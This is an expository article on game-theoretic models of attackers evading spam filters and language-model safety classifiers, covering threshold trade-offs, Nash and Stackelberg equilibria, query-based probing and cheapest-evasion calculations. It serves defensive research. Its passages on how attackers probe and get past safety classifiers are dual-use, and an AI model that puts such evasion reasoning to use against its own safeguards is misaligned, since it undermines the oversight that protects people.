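# Game-theoretic models of attacks on content filters and safety classifiers

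## Filters, attackers and the terms of a game

A content filter is any rule or model that decides whether a message goes through or gets flagged. Mail providers use filters against spam, and social platforms use them against prohibited posts. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use safety classifiers, which are filters that check a model's input or output for forbidden content. All of these filters face attackers, the people or programs that try to get forbidden content through. Attackers mainly use evasion, which means changing a message so that it passes the filter but still serves their purpose.

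Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) traces its use in studying attacks on classifiers to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, which treated classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Most later work on protecting machine-learned systems from attackers kept that frame. The subject matters more now because developers rely on safety classifiers to stop language models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. Attackers can probe such a system by sending messages through the same interface as everyone else.

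### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most filters give each message a score that rises with the estimated chance that the message is forbidden, and flag everything above a threshold. Some harmless messages score high and some attacks score low, so every threshold produces errors, which are either false alarms (harmless messages that are flagged) or misses (attacks that are not). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

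Catching a few more attacks can mean many more false alarms. Suppose a filter receives a million messages in a day, 100 of which are attacks. At a low threshold, it catches 95 attacks and flags 1% of the harmless messages, or about 10,000 false alarms. At a higher threshold, it catches 70 attacks and flags 0.05% of the harmless messages, or about 500 false alarms. The low threshold catches 25 more attacks but raises roughly 9,500 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if one missed attack does more harm than about 380 false alarms.

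Developers often decide first how many refusals they can tolerate, then accept the resulting miss rate. In most of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. When they ran their final system silently on a month of live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests. The rate for an earlier version was 0.38%, which they describe as an obstacle to deployment. Out of a million requests, the final system would refuse 500 and the earlier version 3,800. Both rates include any real attacks that were flagged, so they are upper bounds on the false-alarm rates.

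Attackers can change a filter's miss rate, which makes it less reliable than the false-alarm rate. Rios Insua and colleagues trained a standard spam filter that missed 19% of spam. When they simulated an attacker who could alter each spam message by a single word, the filter missed 50%. The false-alarm rate stayed the same because the attacker had no reason to alter harmless mail. Testing a filter on past messages measures its performance against attackers who have not yet reacted to it. Game theory is used to predict how they will react.

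### Where a safety classifier sits

A developer can use safety classifiers to check a language model's input, its output, or both. An input classifier can block a request before the model responds, but it has to assess the request without the answer. An output classifier that checks only the answer can miss a harmful meaning that is clear only from the request. Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers used one of each. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first, then repeatedly checks the request and the partial answer together as the model generates more text. Their first version used about 50% more computation than the pair.

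The classifiers run in two stages to reduce compute. The first uses very little compute and checks every exchange, sending about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more. The decision on that traffic is based on the average of the two scores. The first stage can have a low threshold because a false alarm there leads to a second check rather than a refusal. For an attacker, the two stages still work as a single filter that the request and the answer either get through or don't.

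### The parts of a game

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. When timing matters, a full description must also state who moves when and what each player knows at that moment.

The players are the attacker and the defender, who runs the filter. The defender's choices include the training data, the type of model and the threshold. The attacker chooses how to phrase a message, and sometimes whether to send it. The order of moves varies. A defender may publish a rule and leave it in place for a year, or change the filter so often that neither side sees the other's current choice.

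A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values a result. The defender loses from misses and from false alarms. The attacker gains when a message passes, but getting it through may take effort or require weakening the message. The attacker may also face a detection cost, which is the loss from being flagged, such as losing an account or future opportunities. Where chance affects the result, each side compares average payoffs. In the notation of Rios Insua and colleagues, $\psi_D(d,a)$ is the defender's expected payoff when the defender chooses $d$ and the attacker chooses $a$, and $\psi_A(d,a)$ is the attacker's.

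Many introductions begin with zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, because they are the easiest place to learn the terms. Real filtering is rarely zero-sum. For example, a false alarm hurts the defender without helping the attacker.

### Two phrasings and one block

Suppose an attacker can phrase a forbidden message in two ways, A and B. Harmless messages use both phrasings too, and blocking both would cause too many false alarms, so the defender can block only one. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. If the message passes, the attacker gets +1 and the defender −1. If the filter blocks it, the payoffs are reversed.

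| | Attacker sends A | Attacker sends B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender blocks A | defender +1, attacker −1 | defender −1, attacker +1 |
| Defender blocks B | defender −1, attacker +1 | defender +1, attacker −1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the defender blocks A, the attacker's best response is to send B. If the attacker sends B, the defender's best response is to block B. The attacker's best response is then to send A, the defender's is to block A again, and the cycle repeats.

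A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own. In symbols, $(d^*, a^*)$ is an equilibrium if $\psi_D(d^*,a^*) \geq \psi_D(d,a^*)$ for every $d$ and $\psi_A(d^*,a^*) \geq \psi_A(d^*,a)$ for every $a$. None of the four cells in the table is an equilibrium, because in each one the player who gets −1 would gain by switching.

The way out is a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Let the defender block A with probability $q$ and B with probability $1-q$. The attacker's average payoffs are then:

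- from sending A: $q(-1) + (1-q)(+1) = 1 - 2q$
- from sending B: $q(+1) + (1-q)(-1) = 2q - 1$

If $q$ is 0.6, sending B earns 0.2 and sending A loses 0.2, so the attacker always sends B and 60% of the messages pass. One phrasing is better for the attacker at every $q$ except 1/2, where both earn zero. By the same calculation for the defender, the attacker must also send A half of the time, or the defender would do better by always blocking the more common phrasing. When both sides choose each phrasing half of the time, neither can gain by changing, and half of the attacks get through.

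This is a textbook game called matching pennies, in which one player wins if two hidden coins match and the other wins if they differ. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. The theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is unique or easy to find.

The split is even because the payoffs are even. If phrasing A is more persuasive, so that getting it through is worth +3 to the attacker, and nothing else changes, sending A earns $3 - 4q$ on average and sending B still earns $2q - 1$. The two are equal at $q = 2/3$, so the defender should block A two times out of three. The attacker still mixes half and half, because each side's probabilities have to make the other side's two options equally good, and the defender's payoffs have not changed.

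### When the defender moves first

So far, each side has chosen without seeing the other's choice. Often, though, the filter is already running when the attacker starts writing. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first, and the other sees the commitment and responds. To solve it, we work backwards, finding the attacker's best response $a^*(d)$ to each possible filter $d$ and then picking the filter for which $\psi_D(d, a^*(d))$ is highest.

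In the two-phrasing game, a defender who commits to blocking A loses every time if the attacker can observe that commitment. The defender does better by committing to a random choice, blocking A with probability $q$ and the other phrasing otherwise. This holds even if the attacker knows $q$, as long as the attacker cannot see each choice in advance. The attacker will send whichever phrasing the defender blocks less often, so the defender's average payoff is $-|1-2q|$, which is −0.2 for a 60/40 mix and zero for an even one. The best commitment is therefore the even mix, as in the simultaneous game.

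The two answers also agree in a wider class of games. In security games, a defender spreads limited resources over several targets and an attacker picks one. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, under a mild restriction, every strategy that is optimal for a defender who commits first is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) states the restriction as follows: a resource that can protect a set of targets can also protect any smaller part of that set. A defender who cannot tell whether the attacker has been watching can therefore use the committed strategy in either case. But the guarantee fails once the attacker can strike several targets at a time, and a spammer who sends thousands of messages in many phrasings looks more like that case.

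### Common knowledge

These solutions also assume that certain facts are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, know that the other knows them, and so on without end. *Common Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of how this differs from everyone simply knowing a fact. Every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late, while each believes that no other student knows. If one student then announces it, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that everyone knows.

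This difference affects what a filter should block. Suppose the defender blocks A and the attacker learns this from a leak. Both sides now know the rule, but the defender doesn't know that the attacker knows it, so the defender keeps blocking A and misses every message phrased as B. If the defender learns of the leak, it should block B instead. If the attacker then learns that the defender knows, it should go back to A. Each added layer of knowledge about the other side's knowledge reverses the choice. With common knowledge, the layers never end, so neither side can count on being one step ahead, and the even mix of A and B is the only equilibrium.

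How much the players must know depends on the order of moves. Rios Insua and colleagues point out that in the Stackelberg game, the attacker does not need to know the defender's payoffs because it has already seen the defender's choice. The defender still needs to know the attacker's payoffs and beliefs to predict the response. In the standard simultaneous game, each side needs to know the other's payoffs and beliefs.

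### Three levels of attacker knowledge

An attacker with full knowledge of the filter has its model, parameters and training data, and can work out in private how it will treat any message. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this a white-box attack and says the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case. Rios Insua and colleagues note that almost no attacker outside an organisation's own staff has such knowledge.

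Attackers who don't know the filter's internals have to learn from queries, which are messages they send to the filter and whose outcome they can see. NIST divides these black-box attacks by what the filter returns. In a score-based attack, it returns its score for each query. In a decision-based attack, it returns only the verdict, flagged or passed, as when a chatbot user gets a bare refusal.

An attacker learns much more from a filter's scores than from its verdicts. Suppose the filter has a threshold of 0.50, and the attacker's first message scores 0.80 and the second 0.60. The scores show that the second message came closer to passing, but the verdicts are two identical refusals. The attacker can still learn from repeated verdicts. In the two-phrasing game, a single query exposes a filter that always blocks the same phrasing. If the defender instead randomizes 60/40 between the two phrasings,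 the attacker needs about a hundred queries to distinguish that mix from an even one with reasonable confidence, and each flagged query may bring a detection penalty.

Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker may know what type of model the defender uses but not its parameters, or may have similar training data. Rios Insua and colleagues pair white-box attacks with the Stackelberg game, black-box attacks with the simultaneous game, and gray-box attacks with a sequential game in which the defender holds some private information. The pairing is only approximate for black-box attacks, because an attacker who sends a few hundred queries before the real attempt learns something about what the defender chose and is better described as moving second with partial information.

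## How an attacker responds to a filter it knows

In the early 2000s, spam filters that learned from past mail worked well until spammers changed their wording, and engineers had to rebuild the filters by hand each time. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to automate the rebuilding in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They trained a filter on untouched mail, calculated how a spammer who knew that filter would change each message, and built a corrected filter that allowed for those changes. Later models also assumed a calculating spammer but differed on who moves first.

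### Finding the cheapest change

The filter was naive Bayes, the standard method for spam at the time. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in harmless mail, treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, and adds the evidence up:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Here $x_i$ is one feature of message $x$, such as whether it contains a particular word. Words more common in spam raise the score, and words more common in harmless mail lower it.

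In the experiments, the defender earns 1 for each message the filter classifies correctly, loses 1 for each spam message it misses, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each false alarm, depending on the test. The attacker earns 20 for each spam message that passes, minus the cost of the changes. The theory also allows for a detection cost, but the experiments set it to zero.

The attacker looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets a message through. Suppose change $j$ costs $w_j$ and lowers the score by $r_j$, and the message's score is above the filter's threshold by an amount $\text{gap}(x)$. The attacker chooses a set of changes $S$ to

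$$\text{minimise } \sum_{j \in S} w_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in S} r_j \geq \text{gap}(x),$$

changing each feature at most once. If the cheapest set costs less than the attacker would gain from passing, the attacker makes the changes. Otherwise the message goes out unaltered. Finding the exact minimum can take very long when there are many features, but Dalvi and colleagues' approximate method took half a second per email at most on average.

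### Correcting the filter

The defender can run the same calculation. If the defender knows that the attacker turns message $x$ into $A(x)$, the chance of seeing some message $x'$ among the altered spam is

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \,:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}).$$

The defender adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that would end up as $x'$. Suppose $x'$ makes up 1 in a million spam messages and 10 in a million harmless ones, so the original filter passes it. If the attacker would turn another 200 in a million spam messages into $x'$, its share of spam rises to 201 in a million. It is then about 20 times as common in spam as in harmless mail, so the corrected filter flags it.

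Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 harmless ones from a linguistics mailing list. They simulated an attacker who could add up to 20 words to a message, and another who could replace up to 20 words with synonyms. With a false alarm costing ten times as much as a miss, the results were:

| | Misses (of 481) | False alarms (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter, no attack | 94 | 2 |
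| Original filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Corrected filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Original filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Corrected filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past the original filter. Correcting the filter for this attack almost exactly undid it, because the defender could work out which changes the attacker would make. The messages that still got through were mostly ones that the original filter would have missed even without the added words.

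The false alarms disappeared because the model assumes that an attacker will disguise any message the original filter would flag, provided the disguise takes little enough effort. The corrected filter therefore treats such a message as harmless when it arrives undisguised. This clears the harmless messages that the original filter flagged by mistake, but it would also let through undisguised spam from a sender who didn't know about the filter.

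Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows all of the other's parameters, including the attacker's costs and the filter's probabilities. They call this unlikely in practice but think each side can usually make a rough guess. They also assume that the attacker doesn't expect the filter to correct for the attack, which leaves the defender one step ahead.

When both sides could keep adapting in the word-adding test, the defender's payoff kept alternating between two values. Harmless-looking words became suspicious once spammers had used them. The spammers then dropped those words, which made them look harmless again, and the cycle repeated, much as the players in the two-phrasing game kept switching between A and B.

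### A worked example

A defender can also respond by changing only the threshold. Suppose a message scores 5 and the filter flags anything that scores 4 or more. The attacker can replace word X, which costs 1.5 and lowers the score by 2, or word Y, which costs 2 and lowers the score by 3. Each added harmless word costs 1 and lowers the score by 1.

Adding one word lowers the score to 4, which the filter still flags. Adding two words evades the filter at a cost of 2. Replacing X lowers the score to 3 at a cost of only 1.5, so it is the lowest-cost evasion. Replacing Y removes more points per unit of cost, but the attacker doesn't need the extra point.

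If the defender lowers the threshold to 3, replacing X no longer works. The easiest evasion is now to replace Y, which takes 2 units of effort. At a threshold of 2, the attacker has to replace Y and add a word, which takes 3 units. The table also includes assumed numbers of false alarms for a day with 10,000 harmless messages.

| Threshold | Cheapest evasion | Cost to the attacker | False alarms |
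|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | replace X | 1.5 | 10 |
| 3 | replace Y | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | replace Y, add one word | 3 | 200 |

If getting the message through is worth 1.8 to the attacker, a threshold of 3 makes evasion unprofitable. If it's worth 2.5, the attacker's payoff falls by 0.5 but the message still gets through, and the defender has 30 more false alarms without catching anything.

*Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) describes SpamAssassin, a popular spam filter, as running a series of tests on each email, adding up the scores, and flagging the email if the total is above a threshold that the user sets. The filter also uses a modified form of naive Bayes.

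### What the order of moves changes

In the example so far, the defender leads by picking a threshold, and the attacker responds. Now suppose the attacker leads by settling on one version of the message and sending it in bulk. The defender sees that version and then picks the threshold. Assume the attacker sends 100 copies and a miss does as much harm as a false alarm.

When the defender moves first and passing the filter is worth 1.8 to the attacker, the defender's best choice is a threshold of 3. The attacker gives up, and the defender's only losses are the 40 false alarms. At a threshold of 4, the defender would lose 110, from 100 misses and 10 false alarms.

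When the attacker moves first, replacing X doesn't help, because the defender will see the new version and lower the threshold to 3. Replacing Y works, because catching a message that scores 2 would cause 200 false alarms, which is worse for the defender than letting it through. But replacing Y lowers the attacker's payoff by 2, so an attacker who values passing at 1.8 gives up. The defender can then leave the threshold at 4 and lose only 10.

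| Value of passing | Who leads | Threshold | Attacker's choice | Defender's loss | Attacker's gain per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | filter | 3 | gives up | 40 | 0 |
| 1.8 | attacker | 4 | gives up | 10 | 0 |
| 2.5 | filter | 4 | replaces X | 110 | 1 |
| 2.5 | attacker | 4 | replaces Y | 110 | 0.5 |

Moving second helps both sides here. A defender who moves second avoids 30 false alarms that would otherwise be needed to deter the attacker. An attacker who moves second can make the smallest change that gets past the threshold already set, while one who moves first has to make a change large enough that the defender won't find it worthwhile to adjust the threshold to catch it.

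### When the attacker leads

In the notation of the previous section, an attacker who moves first chooses $a$ to maximise $\psi_A(d^*(a), a)$, where $d^*(a)$ is the defender's best response. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues use this version because a defender can retune a filter after seeing the new spam. They assume that each side knows the other's payoffs. They aim to predict how well a filter will work after both sides have adjusted, so a defender can choose which features to rely on.

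In one example, the filter checks a single feature, such as whether an address is on a blacklist. A batch of 1,000 messages contains 800 spam messages, 640 of which have the feature, and 200 harmless messages, 20 of which have it. A false alarm counts as much as three misses. Before any attack, the defender flags every message with the feature, which catches 640 spam messages and causes 20 false alarms. The defender doesn't flag the rest because that would catch another 160 spam messages but cause 180 more false alarms, which count as much as 540 misses.

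The attacker can remove the feature from some of the spam, although a changed message is worth less. Each removal gets one more message past the filter. After 380 removals, 540 spam messages lack the feature, and the defender is indifferent between passing and flagging all messages without it. After one more removal, the defender would do better to flag everything, and no spam would get through. The attacker stops at 380 of the 640, or 19/32. The filter now misses 540 of the 800 spam messages, up from 160.

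If a false alarm is as bad as six misses, the result is worse for the defender. Flagging messages without the feature is never worthwhile, so the attacker can keep removing the feature from spam until only 120 spam messages still have it. At that point, the 20 false alarms do as much harm as the 120 catches prevent, and the defender might as well pass everything. The feature is then useless, although it caught 80% of spam in old mail and would have ranked highly in a test on that mail. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing features by how well they work after the attacker has reacted.

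The example depends on one attacker controlling all the spam. With hundreds of independent spammers, none would have much reason to stop at 19/32, because each would gain by removing the feature from their own messages, even if that eventually led the defender to block everyone.

### When the filter leads

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) object to models in which the attacker moves first, because the defender then sees the attack before choosing a filter. They argue that the order should be reversed, since spammers can test messages against a filter that is already running. In their model, the defender commits to a set of weights $w$, one for each feature. The attacker sees these weights and then changes each message from $x_i$ to $x'_i$.

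Both sides minimise a cost. With every message given equal importance, as in their experiments, the two costs are

$$\text{defender: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_D(w \cdot x'_i,\, y_i) + \frac{\rho_D}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

$$\text{attacker: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\ell_A(w \cdot x'_i) + \frac{\rho_A}{2}\lVert x'_i - x_i \rVert^2\right]$$

The score of a message is $w \cdot x'_i$, and $y_i$ indicates whether the message is actually spam. The defender's first term is the loss from misclassification, and the second discourages large weights, which tend to fit the training mail too closely. The attacker's first term rises with the score, and the second penalizes changes to the message, heavily when $\rho_A$ is large.

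The defender has to choose $w$ knowing that the attacker will then minimise the second cost. That puts one optimisation problem inside another, which is hard to solve in general. But in the simplest version, where the attacker's loss is the score itself, the best response is

$$x'_i = x_i - \frac{w}{\rho_A}.$$

The attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, which lowers the score by $\lVert w \rVert^2 / \rho_A$. Suppose there are two features and $\rho_A$ is 8. The attacker lowers the score by $16/8 = 2$ points if the weights are 4 and 0, but only by $8/8 = 1$ point if they are 2 and 2. The total weight is the same in both cases, so a defender who expects this response has a reason to spread the weight across features.

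Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on small samples of old email from four collections and tested them on later email. The game-based filters generally beat ordinary ones on the three collections that covered several years. The fourth covered only about three months, and most methods performed about equally well on it, probably because spam had little time to change. Across all four collections, their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Compared with a filter that assumed a zero-sum attacker, it did significantly better in 48 and significantly worse in 9.

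The order of moves mattered much less. The same Stackelberg filter won 16 comparisons and lost 14 against a filter designed for simultaneous play. All the game-based filters also helped less as the training sample grew.

The spam in these collections came from people who were reacting to filters other than the ones tested. The results therefore show that the game-based filters coped better with several years of change in spam, but not that spammers respond as the model predicts.

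### A general response rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, state the attacker's response in a form that covers most of these cases. The defender publishes a filter $f$, with $f(u) = 1$ if message $u$ passes and $-1$ if the filter flags it. Someone who starts with message $x$ sends

$$u^* = \arg\max_u \,\big[f(u) - c(x,u)\big],$$

where $c(x,u)$ is the cost of changing $x$ into $u$. Passing is worth 2 more than getting flagged, so the sender changes a flagged message only if there is a passing version that costs less than 2. A message that already passes stays as it is. Dalvi and colleagues' attacker follows the same rule with 20 in place of 2.

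So every message within a cost of 2 of the passing region will get through. For some kinds of cost, the defender can correct for this by moving the boundary. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do better, and starts to use the number of books in admissions. Parents can then buy books. Suppose a place is worth the price of 20 books to them, and the school wants children whose homes already had more than 50. The school should then require 70 books. Parents with 51 will buy another 19, and parents with 50 or fewer won't find it worthwhile.

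This works because the cost depends only on the starting and ending totals. Hardt and colleagues prove that for costs of this kind, a defender can efficiently learn a filter close to the best possible. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best filter is NP-hard, which means no fast method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the difficulty to finding local optima, filters that no small change would improve.

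Moving the boundary also burdens honest people. A family that already had 60 books must now buy 10 more to be accepted, and in the model it does. But someone who posts a harmless message usually hasn't studied the filter and won't rewrite the message to suit it, so a stricter boundary causes a false alarm. Dalvi and colleagues instead assume that only the attacker changes anything, which fits content filtering better.

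### Whether the assumptions hold

All four models give the attacker full information about the filter or about how the defender will choose it. Lowd and Meek call perfect knowledge of the filter an "unrealistic assumption" in *Adversarial Learning*, and study how an attacker could learn enough about it. The assumption is still useful as a worst case. In the worked example, the threshold of 3 stops every attacker who values passing at less than 2, however much they know about the filter.

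A filter designed for a fully informed attacker is still vulnerable if it relies on the attacker responding in one particular way. Dalvi and colleagues' corrected filter passes undisguised spam because a fully informed attacker would have disguised it, so an attacker who doesn't know the filter can be more dangerous to it than one who does.

The defender also has to know what changes cost the attacker, and a small mistake can leave the defender worse off than keeping the original threshold. In the worked example, a defender who thinks passing is worth 1.8 to the attacker and replacing Y costs 2 will lower the threshold to 3. If replacing Y really costs 1.7, the attacker will replace it and get through. The defender then loses 140, from 100 misses and 40 false alarms, compared with 110 at the original threshold.

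Hardt and colleagues tested how well their filter works when its estimates of spammers' costs are wrong, using 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half of the reviews were spam. They assigned a rough cost to changing each of 15 features, then simulated spammers whose real costs were different. Their filter still beat a standard classifier, even when the estimates were well off and the spammers made only small changes. However, the simulated spammers always chose their best response, so the test did not cover spammers who choose badly or have other goals.

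The hardest cost to measure is how much less useful a message becomes to the attacker when they change it. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues point out that a spammer could send a genuine call for papers from an academic journal, which would easily pass the filter but wouldn't sell anything. Hardt and colleagues try to include this loss in their costs. Their test assigns a high cost to removing a link from a spam review, because the link is often the point of the review, and a low cost to changing the number of words.

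The other models are cruder. Dalvi and colleagues' synonym test penalizes every replacement equally, whether or not the sentence still makes sense. Brückner and Scheffer penalize the distance between two lists of features, and their solution lets the attacker choose any list, even one that matches no readable email. An attack with a low penalty in such a model may be impossible to carry out, so the model can overstate the threat. It can also understate the threat if a spammer finds a completely different wording that sells just as well.

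An attacker trying to get past a safety classifier wants a useful answer from the language model, so what the attacker loses by changing a request is some of the answer's usefulness. The distance between the original and changed requests is a poor measure of this loss, because changing one word can ruin the answer and rewriting the whole request may leave it just as useful.

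## Computing a filter that is stable against its attacker

If a mail provider retrains its filter every night and spammers rewrite their templates just as often, neither side sees the other's current choice, so a model in which one side moves first fits poorly. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) treated this case as a static game, in which both sides choose once, at the same time. It proposed a way to compute a filter that is the defender's half of a Nash equilibrium. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2011) corrected and extended the method.

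### Two costs that are not opposites

The two cost functions have the same parts as in the Stackelberg model of the previous section, with feature weights $w$ and altered messages $x'_i$:

$$\theta_D(w,x') = \sum_i c_{D,i}\,\ell_D(w \cdot x'_i,\, y_i) + \frac{\rho_D}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

$$\theta_A(w,x') = \sum_i c_{A,i}\,\ell_A(w \cdot x'_i) + \frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_i \lVert x'_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

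The new factors $c_{D,i}$ and $c_{A,i}$ are weights for how much message $i$ matters to each side, and each set adds up to 1. In one version, both sides use the logistic loss. For a message with score $s$, the defender's loss is $\log(1+e^{-y_i s})$, where $y_i$ is 1 for spam and −1 for harmless mail, and the sender's loss is $\log(1+e^{s})$. For a spam message that scores 2, the defender's loss is 0.13 and the sender's is 2.13. At a score of −2, the two losses swap.

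The two sides can value the same message differently, so the game is not zero-sum. Brückner and Scheffer tested a case in which a provider can delete the spam it detects but has to store everything else. A large undetected spam message then takes up more of the provider's storage than a small one, while the spammer values both equally. At almost every level of harmless mail delivered, a Nash filter that accounted for both sides' weights needed less storage than the other methods. When both sides weighted all messages equally, this advantage disappeared, and a filter built for a zero-sum game did slightly better than the Nash filter on one email collection and about equally well on the other.

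In the later paper, the "sender" stands for everyone who sends mail, honest or not, so both players lose when a harmless message is blocked. Honest senders can also change their messages, but at equilibrium they hardly do. The average harmless message gains at most one word and loses at most one, while the average spam message gains between 7 and 24 words and loses between 7 and 31, depending on the collection and the type of filter.

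### When there is exactly one equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, two careful players can still do badly if each plans for a different one. Suppose a provider can treat either of two header formats, F or G, as the mark of honest mail, and honest senders must use one of them. If both sides pick F, the mail arrives and each side gains 1. The same is true of G, so both matching choices are equilibria. But if the provider picks F and the senders pick G, the filter blocks honest mail and each side loses, say, 100. The matching choices remain equilibria however large this loss is, so there is no limit to how much a mismatch can hurt both sides.

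Brückner and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that rule out a second equilibrium. At least one equilibrium exists if three things hold:

- Both losses are smooth and convex, meaning that they never curve downward.
- Both penalties curve upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount.
- The weights and the changes stay within fixed limits, and any mixture of two allowed choices is also allowed.

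For the equilibrium to be unique, the two losses must also have the same curvature at every score. In addition, either both sides give each message the same importance, or the cost of changing one message doesn't depend on changes to the others. Finally, the penalties must be strong enough:

$$\rho_D\,\rho_A > \frac{\tau^2}{\lambda_D\,\lambda_A}\sum_i c_{D,i}\,c_{A,i}$$

Here $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_A$ are the smallest curvatures of the two penalties before multiplying by $\rho_D$ and $\rho_A$, and $\tau$ is half the largest value of $|\ell'_D + \ell'_A|$, where $\ell'$ is the slope of a loss. If the losses are exact opposites, the slopes cancel, $\tau$ is zero, and any positive penalties are enough. With the logistic loss, the maximum occurs on harmless mail, which both sides want to score low. Shared interests also create the second equilibrium in the header example.

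For the logistic filter with equal importance for every message, the sufficient condition for a unique equilibrium reduces to $\rho_D\rho_A \geq 1$. If the sender's penalty $\rho_A$ is 8, the defender's penalty $\rho_D$ must be at least 1/8. A defender can meet the condition by raising its own penalty, which shrinks the weights and makes the filter blunter, or by assuming a higher penalty for the sender, who then changes messages less. A game that fails the condition may still have only one equilibrium.

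The 2009 paper had claimed uniqueness without requiring a minimum for the penalties, as long as one loss rises with the score and the other falls. In 2010, Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. The proof split a matrix into two parts and showed that each had a stability property, but the sum of two such matrices can lack that property.

### Why alternating can fail

An obvious way to look for the equilibrium is to take turns, training the filter against the current spam, then changing the spam to suit the new filter, and so on. A small example shows when this works. Take one spam message with a single feature whose value is 6. To keep the arithmetic short, let the sender's loss be the score itself and the defender's loss be minus the score:

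$$\theta_D = -w x' + \frac{\rho_D}{2}w^2, \qquad \theta_A = w x' + \frac{\rho_A}{2}(x'-6)^2$$

The best responses are $w = x'/\rho_D$ and $x' = 6 - w/\rho_A$. With $\rho_A = 1$, alternating from the unaltered message gives:

| $\rho_D$ | Weights in successive rounds | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, … | 2 |
| 1 | 6, 0, 6, 0, … | 3 |
| 0.5 | 12, −12, 36, −60, … | 4 |

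Each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $-1/(\rho_D\rho_A)$. The process settles if the product of the penalties is above 1, repeats forever if it equals 1, and swings ever more widely if it is below 1. If the weights are limited, the widening swings turn into a permanent cycle. The game has exactly one equilibrium in all three cases, so a unique equilibrium doesn't guarantee that alternation will reach it. In Dalvi and colleagues' word-adding test, the defender's payoff similarly kept switching between two values.

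Each side overreacts because it responds as if the other side will stay where it is. Smaller steps prevent this. With $\rho_D = 1$, if the two sides start from $w = 0$ and $x' = 6$ and each moves only halfway to its best response in every round, the weights after the first six rounds are 3, 4.5, 4.5, 3.75, 3 and 2.625. They keep oscillating around 3 by smaller and smaller amounts and converge to it.

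Brückner and colleagues' first algorithm does this with a step size that it chooses anew each time. It measures how far a pair of choices is from equilibrium by adding up what each side could save by changing alone. When all messages matter equally, this is

$$V(w,x') = \max_{\bar w}\big[\theta_D(w,x') - \theta_D(\bar w,x')\big] + \max_{\bar x}\big[\theta_A(w,x') - \theta_A(w,\bar x)\big].$$

$V$ is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The algorithm computes each side's best response to the other, moves both sides' choices toward those responses by the largest step that lowers $V$ enough, and repeats until the choices stop changing. The defender then installs $w$ and discards the altered messages, which were only a prediction of future spam.

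The other algorithm avoids computing full best responses. It takes a trial step to lower each side's loss, computes the slopes of both losses at that point, and uses them for the real step. Each step takes much less time than in the first algorithm, but it often needs several thousand steps. Training a Nash filter with the first algorithm took up to 150 times as long as training an ordinary filter.

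Brückner and colleagues tested the theory by running both algorithms from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. All runs reached the same filter whenever the penalties satisfied the condition, and also when the product of the penalties was a quarter of the required value. At much lower values, some runs failed to settle or moved toward different equilibria.

### Tests on email

Brückner and colleagues used four collections of dated email, with between 75,000 and 170,000 messages each. They first simulated a sender who either changes nothing or makes the equilibrium changes. They scored filters by the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are really spam with the share of spam that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1. The results for logistic regression and its Nash version were:

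| Collection | Unaltered mail: ordinary | Unaltered mail: Nash | Altered mail: ordinary | Altered mail: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

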